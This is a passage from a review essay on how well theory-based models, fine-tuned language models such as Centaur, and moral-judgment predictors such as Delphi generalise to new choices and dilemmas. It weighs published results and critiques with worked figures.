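So a model can be a theory and still fail to transfer. Einsiedler found that the formulas alone rule out little conceivable behaviour, and that the published parameter values rule out most of the rest. Much of what carried over was therefore knowledge about typical people, learned from earlier data. The percentages somewhat understate how well the published values can predict, because they come from scoring randomly drawn values one at a time. Averaging the predictions from all the draws gives a squared error no larger than the average for individual draws. The published values also fit losses less well than gains.

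### From one set of games to another

Theories of strategic play have also failed on new cases. Liang describes tests of the Level-1 model, in which a player assumes that her opponent is equally likely to make any move and picks the move with the best average payoff. The model predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to recognize games where the model would predict badly, generated new games of that kind and had people play them. The model predicted their choices poorly, although they followed consistent patterns.

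Fudenberg and Liang improved the Level-1 model by studying games where it failed and a machine learning algorithm predicted correctly. They noticed that players in these games were avoiding risk. Suppose one move pays 10 or 0, depending on the opponent, and another always pays 4. The Level-1 model picks the first move, which averages 5. But players who value a payoff at its square root pick the second, because it is worth 2 to them and the first averages 1.58. With risk aversion added, the model predicted as well as the algorithm on the existing games and continued to predict well on new ones, including those in Külpmann and Kuzmics's study of games with three moves.

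The original theory failed under covariate shift, as the forest did with lotteries. It had succeeded on laboratory games partly because of which games experimenters chose to run. The corrected theory transferred better because it included a fact about players that the first version lacked. Liang cites a similar advantage for structural models in choosing cash-transfer policies for new places, but calls for more evidence on how general the pattern is.

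### From one kind of choice to another

*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) uses a much stronger theory-free method and a wider range of choices. Its data come from 1,000 American adults who had completed 26 price lists. On each list, a person chooses between two options row by row as the terms change, and her answer is the row where she switches. The lists cover eight areas, including risk, losses, waiting for money and sharing it with others.

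Aguiar hid all of a person's answers in one area and used TabFM, a Google model pretrained on artificial tables of data, to predict them from the person's answers in the other areas. Its average error was 17% lower than the error from always guessing the median answer. The gain disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the visible answers between people, so it came from information about the individual. In CPC18, by contrast, no entrant could improve on the group average when predicting particular people.

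Aguiar built a hybrid by replacing the last stage of TabFM with a single rule for valuing options, which was the same for every area. Even when he fitted this rule without any answers from the hidden area, the hybrid kept 78% of TabFM's improvement over the median. A rule fitted to gambles and delayed payments, for example, also worked for sharing money, given TabFM's internal description of the person and the task.

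In every test, however, TabFM also received 100 other people's answers to the list it had to predict. The hidden area was therefore not new to the model, which never had to predict answers to a list that nobody had completed.

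## Language models trained on human choices and tested on new experiments

A model that predicts choices in an experiment nobody has completed must work from a description of the experiment. Language models can take such descriptions as input, and several teams have trained them on records of human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced one such model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* and tested it on experiments outside its training data.

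### How Centaur learned from 160 experiments

Binz and colleagues rewrote the data from 160 psychological experiments as text. Their collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices made by about 60,000 people. Oh and Gobet later trained their models on these choices. Each transcript covers one person's session. The transcript of a gardening task, for example, begins with instructions to learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. For every trial, it then records how leafy and branchy the tree was, which key the participant pressed to plant or reject it, and how many points she got.

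The researchers took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on the transcripts. They kept its 70 billion parameters fixed and added a small number of new ones. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a matrix W, the same layer of Centaur computes

XW + αXL₁L₂,

where α is a fixed weight and training changes only L₁ and L₂. These two matrices are narrow. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers, while L₁ (8,000 by 8) and L₂ (8 by 8,000) hold 128,000 between them. Over the whole model, the new parameters came to 0.15% of the old ones.

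Centaur's training counted only errors in predicting human choices, not the wording of the instructions. The error for each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the option the person chose. Guessing at random gives an error of 0.69 nats with two options and 1.10 with three.

This procedure includes no claim about how people choose, so Centaur counts as theory-free, though it starts from whatever Llama had already learned about people from text.

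### From new participants to a new kind of task

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which are theory-based models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks. These are the average errors:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
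| Changed task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New kind of task | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first test, the researchers had held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur's error of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur predicted choices better than the cognitive model in all but one experiment.

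The second test used the two-step task. In the version included in Psych-101, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then looks for treasure there. The test version changed the wording by replacing the spaceships with magic carpets, but kept the same underlying problem.

The third test used a game called Maggie's farm, which adds a third option to the horizon task, in which people choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. This was close to a strict generalization test, because the cognitive model kept the parameter values that fitted the horizon task. The cognitive model failed, with an error only slightly lower than guessing would give. Centaur's success is evidence against the view that theory-free predictors fail outside their training data, although the comparison was uneven. The cognitive model was fitted to one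 experiment, while Centaur was trained on 160, some of which had more than three options, so a three-option game was within the range of its training data.

The last test used logical reasoning questions modelled on the admission test for American law schools. Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101, and they could not find a cognitive model that would transfer to it from the other tasks. Fine-tuning reduced the error here too, but an error of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of 19%, about the same as guessing among five options. That comparison may be too harsh, because a grammar experiment from the same study mixed five-option questions with numerical self-ratings, and if this experiment did too, it has no single chance level. In either case, Centaur predicted people's responses better than Llama did, but the result doesn't establish that it predicted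 them well.

In all these tests, the cognitive models used one set of parameter values for everyone, while Centaur could pick up each participant's habits from the session so far. Psychologists usually fit cognitive models to each participant separately, so using shared values put them at a disadvantage, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

Success on the two-step task may also need less human data than it seems to. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the task's structure without training them on the task. These models came close to Centaur's fit, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good fit is not evidence of a human-like process, much as Hoffman argued about formulas for judges.

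### Predictions without the task

Critics asked whether Centaur uses the description of a task at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well, including the gardening task. They tried three changes:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of choices.
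- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two of the tasks when it was given only the sequence of choices. Every change made its predictions worse, so it was using some of the deleted material. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

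The false instruction is the weakest part of this case. In the transcript, the participant has already pressed other keys many times, so she is evidently not obeying an order to press J, and a good predictor of her next choice should disregard it. Deleting the instructions also does not hide the task completely, because the trial records in the gardening task mention planting trees and the points each one earned.

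Centaur's performance when given only the sequence of choices is more troubling. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that much of Centaur's advantage came from dependencies between successive choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Centaur beat cognitive models on some tasks even without a task description. When Xie and Zhu removed the choice history, it did worse than those models on other tasks.

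This objection matters for the generalization tests because people's tendency to repeat or alternate keys carries over to almost any laboratory task with two keys. A model could therefore predict unseen experiments better by learning this tendency and nothing about the new problem. The tendency would not help it predict a single verdict, such as whether the hosts of the New Year's party act wrongly, because there is no earlier sequence of choices to continue.

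### What happens when the content disappears

Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut explanation on many more experiments, using eight of their own smaller models trained on Psych-101. They removed information in stages and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − error with the altered prompt)/(ln k − error with the full prompt)

Here k is the number of options. If a model's error on a two-option task rises from 0.45 to 0.49, R is 0.20/0.24, or about 0.84. A value of 0 means that the model does no better than guessing, and a negative value means that it does worse. These are the averages over 27 experiments:

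| Prompt | Share retained (R) |
| --- | --- |
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Details of stimuli and feedback masked as well | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and a list of permitted answers | −0.26 |

The third condition kept the form of the text but replaced the details with phrases such as "some points" and "a shape". Replacing the details accounted for 75.7% of the total loss between the full transcript and the bare choices. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5%, which agrees with Liu and Ding's finding that Centaur can do without them. The models therefore depended heavily on what participants saw and what happened after each choice, so choice history alone cannot explain their accuracy. It may still explain much of their accuracy on particular tasks. Xie and Zhu found that choice history gave accurate predictions on the two sequential tasks they examined,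 and four of the 27 experiments clearly departed from the usual order of decline.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The trials were independent, and shuffling them hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the other, people chose between smaller amounts of money now and larger amounts later. Each offer depended on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A model that had learned how the two tasks work should produce both results.

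A model that only lacked information should fall to chance, though, and these models fell below it because they made confident wrong predictions. They had not been trained on masked transcripts, so the unfamiliar format probably caused part of the drop. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) separates the effect of the missing information from that of the format by retraining models without the information as well as altering the input of models already trained. The data came from artificial players with known rules, who chose among four options with drifting payoffs. In one version, the players chose only by the rewards they had learned, apart from some random choices. A Llama model trained on their choices without the rewards had an error of 0.475, compared with 0.392 with the rewards and 1.386 for guessing.

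Past choices can predict behaviour well even when rewards drive it, because a player who keeps returning to an option has usually been rewarded for choosing it. So Centaur's success with choice histories is not evidence that people ignored the task.

In a second test, Xie replaced the rewards in each player's record with those of a different player and left the choices unchanged. The true rule's error rose by 2.07 nats, but that of the Llama model trained with rewards rose by only 0.19. Llama had predicted the original choices well, but it responded far too little to a change in the rewards that caused them. A simple learning model predicted less accurately than Llama (0.556), but its probabilities changed more like the true rule's. In another task, where players searched a grid for rewards, Llama did better than the simple model on both measures. The first task shows that a predictor can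 do well on the actual record and still poorly predict what a person would have chosen had the rewards been different, though how poorly depends on the task.

### Predicting the next choice and generating a whole run

All the scores so far measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice from that person's real earlier choices. A researcher simulating an experiment before running it has no real choices to supply, so the model has to base each new choice on the ones it has already generated, as the learning models did in Ahn and colleagues' third test.

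Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a reversal task. One of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the odds swap. Suppose a player picks the first option for 55 trials and the second for the remaining 45. Of the 99 choices after the first, 98 repeat the previous one, so a model that always expects a repeat with probability 98/99 has an average error of 0.06 nats, which looks excellent. But when the model generates the choices itself, it has only about a 10% chance of switching in the ten trials after the swap, because its predictions don't depend on rewards.

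They found a milder form of this problem in Centaur. It predicted the choices of artificial players in the reversal task better than Llama did, but it adapted less in its own simulated runs. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to alternate at random. Llama produced more human-like reversals, so fine-tuning improved prediction on this task but apparently damaged simulation.

The two teams disagree about the horizon task, which was part of Centaur's training. In their own simulations, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues examined how choices changed during play. People explore more when they have more choices left and then settle on the better option, but Centaur's runs showed neither this effect of the horizon nor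 a comparable improvement over the trials. The findings are partly compatible, since a simulated player can earn a human-like total without reaching it the way people do. But anyone planning an experiment on exploration would need simulations that show the pattern Centaur did not reproduce.

Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. Participants must discover from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. A cognitive model designed for this kind of task beat Centaur at both prediction and simulation. Centaur kept using old rules after they had changed, and stopped using correct ones, far more often than people do.

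Simulated choices can be useful when errors have no chance to build up. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* describes a system in which language models proposed theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings, designed experiments to distinguish the theories, and revised them over 25 rounds. Centaur replaced the human participants in every round. The better of the two final theories had a mean squared error of 0.021 on ten experiments with real people. Take-The-Best, a rule that uses only the most reliable rating on which the products differ, had an error of 0.110. Theories that the same system had developed with real participants had a slightly lower error, 0.018, but they came from those same ten experiments.

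The products task suited Centaur because the trials were independent and gave no feedback, and because Psych-101 contains a version of the task with yes-or-no ratings. Simulation was also less demanding than forecasting, because the simulator only had to reproduce the differences that separated one theory from another.

### Familiar and unseen experiments

Oh and Gobet tested their eight main models on the eighteen unseen experiments mentioned under premise 1. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.244 nats on these experiments, compared with 0.028 on familiar ones. The unseen experiments came from Psych-201, which succeeded Psych-101 and contains 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 people.

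On familiar experiments, size hardly mattered after fine-tuning. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur if the added matrices were wide enough. On unseen experiments, larger models kept most of the advantage they had before fine-tuning. A tenfold increase in size improved Alibaba's Qwen models by 0.118 nats on these experiments before fine-tuning and by 0.104 after. Binz and colleagues had found the same with a smaller Centaur, which did nearly as well as the large one close to its training data but generalized less reliably.

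All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on Psych-101, but only three did on the unseen experiments. The second result understates the benefit of fine-tuning, because the best untuned model has 14 billion parameters and most of the fourteen are much smaller, so the comparison also reflects size. The best of the eight main models had an error of 0.788, compared with 0.869 for the best untuned model.

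More participants in the same experiments would probably not help much, since each doubling of the training data brought a smaller gain than the last. Oh and Gobet suspect that more kinds of experiment would help more, but they could not test this because each of their subsets of Psych-101 included all 160 experiments. They recommend using their models to estimate the noise ceiling of familiar experiments, but consider such estimates unvalidated for unfamiliar ones.

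### Assistants as models of people

Most researchers who use language models in place of participants use commercial assistants without fine-tuning them on human choices. Companies make these assistants by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training it further to follow requests and reason correctly. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used Psych-201 to compare base models with the assistants built from them.

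The base models nearly always predicted people better than the models trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small but have grown. Among Qwen models that follow instructions, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The further-trained models also picked the human answer less often, so overconfidence cannot fully explain the gap. The effect was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models absorb human biases from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

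Further training does not always have this effect. It depends on whether the training rewards correct answers or the answers people give. Centaur is also a base model with additional training, and it predicted people better than its base model on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10).

Newer assistants can get better at predicting people's answers and still fall further behind their own base models. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, including reasoning about physical causes, other people's beliefs and moral judgment. Larger and more recent models came closer to people's answers. The best accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers to text questions and 43% for videos. Answers from one half of the human participants accounted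 for 93% of the variation in the other half's answers for text and 92% for videos. Models improved much more slowly on these experiments than on tests of mathematics and coding. The newest models in the study date from April 2026, so later ones may match people's answers more closely.

Language models can also predict an individual's choices better when given a record of what that person chose in other tasks. Telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality and education made almost no difference to its predictions in Psych-201. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 601 people each complete several tasks and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. For decisions about risk and delay, the model's error was 0.790 when it was given the person's own choices from the other task, 0.858 when it was given a stranger's,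 and 0.889 when it was given none.

The benefit shrank when the task was new to the model. Asano and colleagues left tasks out of this training and compared their model with a smaller Centaur they had trained. Their model did better than this Centaur on nine of the twelve tasks, but by less than 0.01 nats on seven of those nine.

### What remains of premise 2

Under Premise 2, a theory-free predictor has only its data and a preference for simple rules, but fine-tuned language models also have knowledge from ordinary text. Oh and Gobet trained their models on the same choices with the same method, and the eight main ones fitted those choices almost equally well. Much of the variation in their performance on unseen experiments must therefore come from what they had before fine-tuning, and larger base models had more. As the premise implies, many rules were consistent with the human choices,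 but the knowledge from ordinary text helped to select among them.

A defender of the premise can fairly reply that text is also data. But counting text as data weakens the argument that the premise supports, because having only data then no longer implies that a predictor will fail on a new case.

The results best support the premise as a warning about selecting models. Accuracy on familiar experiments did not indicate which models would do well on new ones, and in Namazova and colleagues' reversal task, the model that was better at predicting people's choices was worse at simulating their behavior.

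These results do not yet show whether theory-based models would predict better than language models. The theory-based model failed on Maggie's farm, while Centaur did not. The theory-based model did better on the card-sorting test, but it was designed for that kind of task. Nobody has published cognitive models' scores for Psych-201. A fair comparison would fix the parameters of cognitive models on earlier experiments, as Busemeyer and Wang require, and test them alongside fine-tuned language models on the eighteen unseen experiments.

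## Moral judgments on new dilemmas

Language models have predicted moral verdicts well, even though a single verdict comes with no earlier choices to extrapolate from. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, 16 rated moral scenarios as examples and asked it to rate 464 others. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings.

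The researchers had doubted that this would work, and they called the result "just one anecdote". They suggested that morality may be an easy subject for a language model because verdicts depend heavily on features that are plain in a description, such as an intentional act, damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. Unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

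### What a correlation of 0.95 measures

The 464 scenarios came from five published papers, so GPT-3.5 may have seen some of them in training. Dillion and colleagues checked that it had not simply memorized them. Such checks can catch copied sentences, but a model can also learn what people think of yelling at waiters from thousands of other texts. At best, most of the scenarios were probably new examples of familiar situations. Later research has the same weakness. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence and found that 66 used a fixed set of cases, which newer models may have seen.

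A high correlation is also easy to reach when every case is plainly good or plainly bad. Schröder and colleagues collected new ratings for 30 of the scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Sixteen averaged between 2.40 and 3.40, and the other fourteen averaged between −3.49 and −1.96. A rule that scored every good deed 1 and every bad deed −1 would correlate 0.99 with those averages. A high correlation on these scenarios therefore shows that a model can sort good deeds from bad ones, but not that it can predict how people respond when a detail changes.

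### Thirty reworded scenarios

To test responses to changed details, Schröder and colleagues used the rewordings described earlier, which kept the text similar but changed its meaning. They assigned 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the rewordings, and gave both sets to four language models, including Centaur and the Llama model it was built from.

| | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, rewordings | Average change in rating |
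| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

In the pair about the elder's beard, changing "shame" to "shave" raised people's average rating by 3.42 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.08. People's average rating changed sign in eight of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. On the reworded versions, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.53, almost the same as the correlation between people's own ratings of the two versions (0.54). This is about what one would expect if the model had kept answering the original questions.

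The instructions warned both people and models that surprising words were not typing errors, which makes it less likely that the models treated "shave" as one. Centaur did no better than Llama, so fine-tuning on millions of choices in psychological experiments did not help here.

### The reply

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, object that many of the rewordings make little sense. One reads "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." When they asked participants how confusing each scenario was, Schröder and colleagues' rewordings averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals. People also disagreed more about how to rate the rewordings. Three members of the 2026 team, Danica Dillion, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray, had also worked on the 2023 paper.

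The team then wrote 72 rewordings of its own, which changed how much help or harm an act did, how vulnerable the victim was, or what the person intended. Their average confusion rating was 1.58. The correlation between models' and people's ratings ranged from 0.89 (GPT-3.5) to 0.95 (GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B). GPT-4o-mini's correlation was 0.94, up from 0.53 on the earlier rewordings. The models' average error was 0.08 points larger than on the original versions, a difference that could be due to chance.

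On Schröder and colleagues' items, the models' error was 1.08 points larger for the rewordings than for the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63, and also adjusting for disagreement among people reduced it to 0.44, which was not statistically significant. Dillion and colleagues conclude that unstable human ratings probably explain much of the models' poor performance.

This explanation covers only part of the failure. With 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% interval around 0.44 runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so it includes both no gap and the whole original gap. Sampling error in the human averages can't explain the largest misses either. About 187 people rated each reworded scenario, so the average of 0.48 for shaving the elder has a standard error of about 0.17, and GPT-4o-mini missed that average by 4.30. Some failures also involved clear sentences. When a campaign to release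 "wrongfully convicted prisoners" became one for "rightfully convicted prisoners", people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81.

The reply is more convincing about how far the failure extends. GPT-4o-mini did well on one set of rewordings and badly on the other, so it could pick up some changes of meaning. It seems to have failed when a word changed but the rest of a familiar sentence stayed almost the same. Schröder and colleagues looked for such cases, which may be rare in ordinary life. The reply's correlations could still overstate the models' accuracy if most of its scenarios were clearly good or bad, so the errors are more informative. GPT-5's typical error on the new scenarios was about 1.05 points and Qwen's about 0.78, on a scale 8 points wide.

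GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is no longer a leading model. Researchers could settle more of the dispute by testing current models on many pairs like the one about prisoners, where both sentences are clear and one word reverses the verdict.

A model would also be more useful if it could indicate when it was likely to be wrong. GPT-5's predictions of which scenarios people would find confusing correlated 0.81 with people's confusion ratings. But its stated confidence in its moral ratings was almost unrelated to its errors (−0.02), so a user could not have relied on that confidence to identify the bad predictions.

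### Delphi and combinations of familiar parts

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi directly on moral verdicts. They started with a language model with 11 billion parameters and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. On examples held back from training, Delphi gave the right judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, an older general-purpose model.

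This was a held-out test, so it says little about unfamiliar kinds of case. Jiang and colleagues also tried compositional cases, where a familiar act combines with a detail that may change the verdict:

| Situation | Delphi's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's OK |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Missing work to go to the hospital | It's okay |
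| Missing work to go to a museum | It's irresponsible |
| Giving a friend a morning lift to the airport | It's helpful |
| Giving a friend a morning lift to the airport after being drunk last night | You shouldn't |

A model could get all three bear cases right by adding up separate scores, such as −2 for "killing a bear", +3 for "to save a child" and +1 for "to please a child", without representing any connection between the bear and the child. The last case is harder, because being drunk last night counts against driving only if the drive comes soon afterwards. Delphi's answer suggests that it had learned some combinations as well as separate effects, but a few examples picked by its builders cannot show how often it succeeded.

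*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to Delphi, objects that such a model can at best mimic the population that supplied its judgments, and does not acquire a generalizable sense of ethics. An outside predictor only needs to mimic that population, so the relevant question is whether Delphi still does so on cases unlike those in the Norm Bank.

One test suggests that Delphi did not generalize to new dilemmas. In *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested it on 62 moral dilemmas from four cognitive science papers. In one, an explosives expert can stop a teenager from accidentally bringing down a building on a crowd only by dropping a cinder block on the teenager's head, which will kill him. Seventy-two percent of people called this permissible. The researchers sorted the dilemmas by people's answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" (40% to 60% saying yes). Delphi's answers matched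 this sorting for 22.6% of the dilemmas.

The scoring was harsh, because 29 of the 62 dilemmas were ambiguous. If Delphi always answered yes or no, it could not have scored above 53%, and coin flips would have scored about 27%. Delphi did no better than the coin flips. GPT-4, the best of the general models tested, scored 42%, while a rule that called every dilemma ambiguous would have scored 47%. These models are old, but Delphi's drop from 92.8% still shows how little we can learn from a held-out score on everyday conduct about dilemmas in which every option does serious harm.

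Models can also change their verdicts when nothing relevant has changed. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short unrelated stories, such as one about a foul smell, to prompts asking for verdicts on 500 Norm Bank situations. The stories shifted the probability of a verdict by an average of 6 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of story. Three of the four models had only three or four billion parameters. A predictor of human judgment should shift only as much as people do. Some experiments have found that irrelevant smells and noises affect people's moral behaviour too, although critics dispute them.

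### Using a network to repair a theory

Theory-free predictors can also help researchers find what a theory leaves out. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million decisions from people in over two hundred countries about how a driverless car should act when it must kill one of two groups. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians.

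Their starting theory gives each group a value,

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ.

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i in the group (a girl, a doctor, a dog) and uᵢ is what saving one of them is worth. Each fₘ is 1 if a moral rule applies to the group and 0 if not, and λₘ is the rule's weight. The starting theory had two rules, which counted against a group if saving it required the car to swerve or if its members were crossing illegally. The probability of saving the left-hand group is then

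e^(v_left)/(e^(v_left) + e^(v_right)).

The obvious way to improve the theory is to look at the dilemmas where its predictions were furthest from people's choices. In a large dataset, however, many of the biggest misses are flukes. If y is the observed result, f the true rate, g the theory's prediction and σ² the variance of the noise, then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

The largest noise terms become more extreme as the number of dilemmas grows. In the dilemma with the largest prediction error, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, while the theory predicted 11.5%. Between 11% and 26% made that choice in 44 similar dilemmas, so it is probable that the 99.4% figure is a data error and the theory's prediction was right.

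Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with a neural network rather than with the raw data. They call this scientific regret minimization, because it focuses on errors that a better model could have avoided. The method works once the network's predictions are closer to the true rates than the noisy data are, which they assumed happened when the network began to predict better than the theory. With small samples, the theory predicted better than the network, as BEAST did on gambles.

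The network's predictions revealed a specific mistake in the theory. In some dilemmas, the car could either stay in its lane and kill a human who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. In one of these, 30% of people let the human die. The network predicted 27%, while the theory predicted 70%.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose saving the human is worth 1 more than saving the animal, but saving the human also carries penalties of 0.8 for illegal crossing and 0.7 for swerving. Saving the human then scores 0.5 lower than saving the animal, and the formula gives it a 38% chance. Adding a rule that humans come before animals, with a weight of 1.5, raises the chance to 73%. Agrawal and colleagues added this rule and others like it, then repeated the comparison, for four rounds in all.

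| Model | Accuracy on held-out decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Rules about swerving and crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Starting theory (both) | 75.6% |
| Theory after four rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Overall accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points, even though the starting theory had been wrong by about 40 points on some dilemmas. Anyone choosing a model by its average score could easily have overlooked those errors.

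The new rule then failed too, on dilemmas that set a criminal against an animal. Agrawal and colleagues had to exempt criminals from it, and they confirmed the exception in a preregistered experiment. New participants saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people. A second experiment supported a subtler pattern, that people penalize children less than adults for crossing illegally, although two of its twelve comparisons did not match the predictions.

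Given enough data, a theory-free network learned regularities that moral theorists might not have thought to include, and people could then state them as rules. The follow-up experiments tested new people but used the same kinds of character and choice, so these results cover only familiar dilemmas. Neither model could make predictions about dilemmas involving a firefighter, because that was not one of the twenty character types. To add one, researchers would have to give the network a new input and train it on more data. They would also need a new value for the theory, but they could at least guess it from the value of a doctor.

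### The same verdict for different reasons

A model may judge a case as people do but interpret it differently. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models' judgments with existing human judgments of a physician who learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models' ratings of the physician's moral character correlated at 0.90 or more with those of one group of 125 people, though each correlation is based on only four averages.

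People and models also rated the physician's motives. These are the changes, on a six-point scale, when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent:

| Rating | People | Five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

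People rated the whistleblower as more dutiful and somewhat more hostile, but no more eager to help others. Every model rated the whistleblower as more eager to help. The models' character ratings also depended less on hostility than people's did. Among people, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower, while for most of the models the change ranged from a drop of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.01.

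This could produce wrong predictions on a new case. Suppose people learn that the physician had a grudge against the colleague who did the billing, and their ratings of hostility rise by three points. If the pattern held, their rating of the physician's character would fall by about 0.4 points, while a model with a figure of 0.02 would lower its rating by only 0.06. But the pattern might not hold, because Wu and Dreher measured motives and character together without varying the motive. Many of the models' ratings were also near the top of the scale, which can make such relationships look weaker than they are.

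Researchers can test a model more reliably by changing one morally relevant fact and checking whether its verdicts change as people's do than by asking for its reasons. About half of the evaluations in Snoswell and colleagues' survey asked for reasons, but this does not solve the problem because a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. Hoffman's first judge shows that people can describe their own judgments inaccurately too.

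Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared how 22 models and 132 people responded to variations of moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of a gang. People became 8 percentage points more willing to break the moral rule when a variation spelled out the benefits of doing so, 11 points when it vividly described the victims' suffering, and 12 points when it made the victims their own family. Most models responded most strongly to the stated benefits, which had the smallest effect on people.

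Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their answers as people did when the dilemmas were varied. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, and its shifts had correlations with theirs of 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the variation. OpenHermes, an older model, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but its shifts had correlations with theirs of 0.52 and 0.61 for two of the three variations.

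The survey was too small to rank the models on how well they predict shifts in judgment between versions of a dilemma. It covered 20 dilemmas in up to four versions, so about 33 people answered each version if respondents were divided evenly. The standard error of the shift in a single dilemma would be around 12 percentage points, as large as the average shifts, so even a perfect predictor of people's true shifts could have scored a low correlation. Reducing that error to 3 points would take roughly 550 people per version.

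## When people allow a rule to be broken

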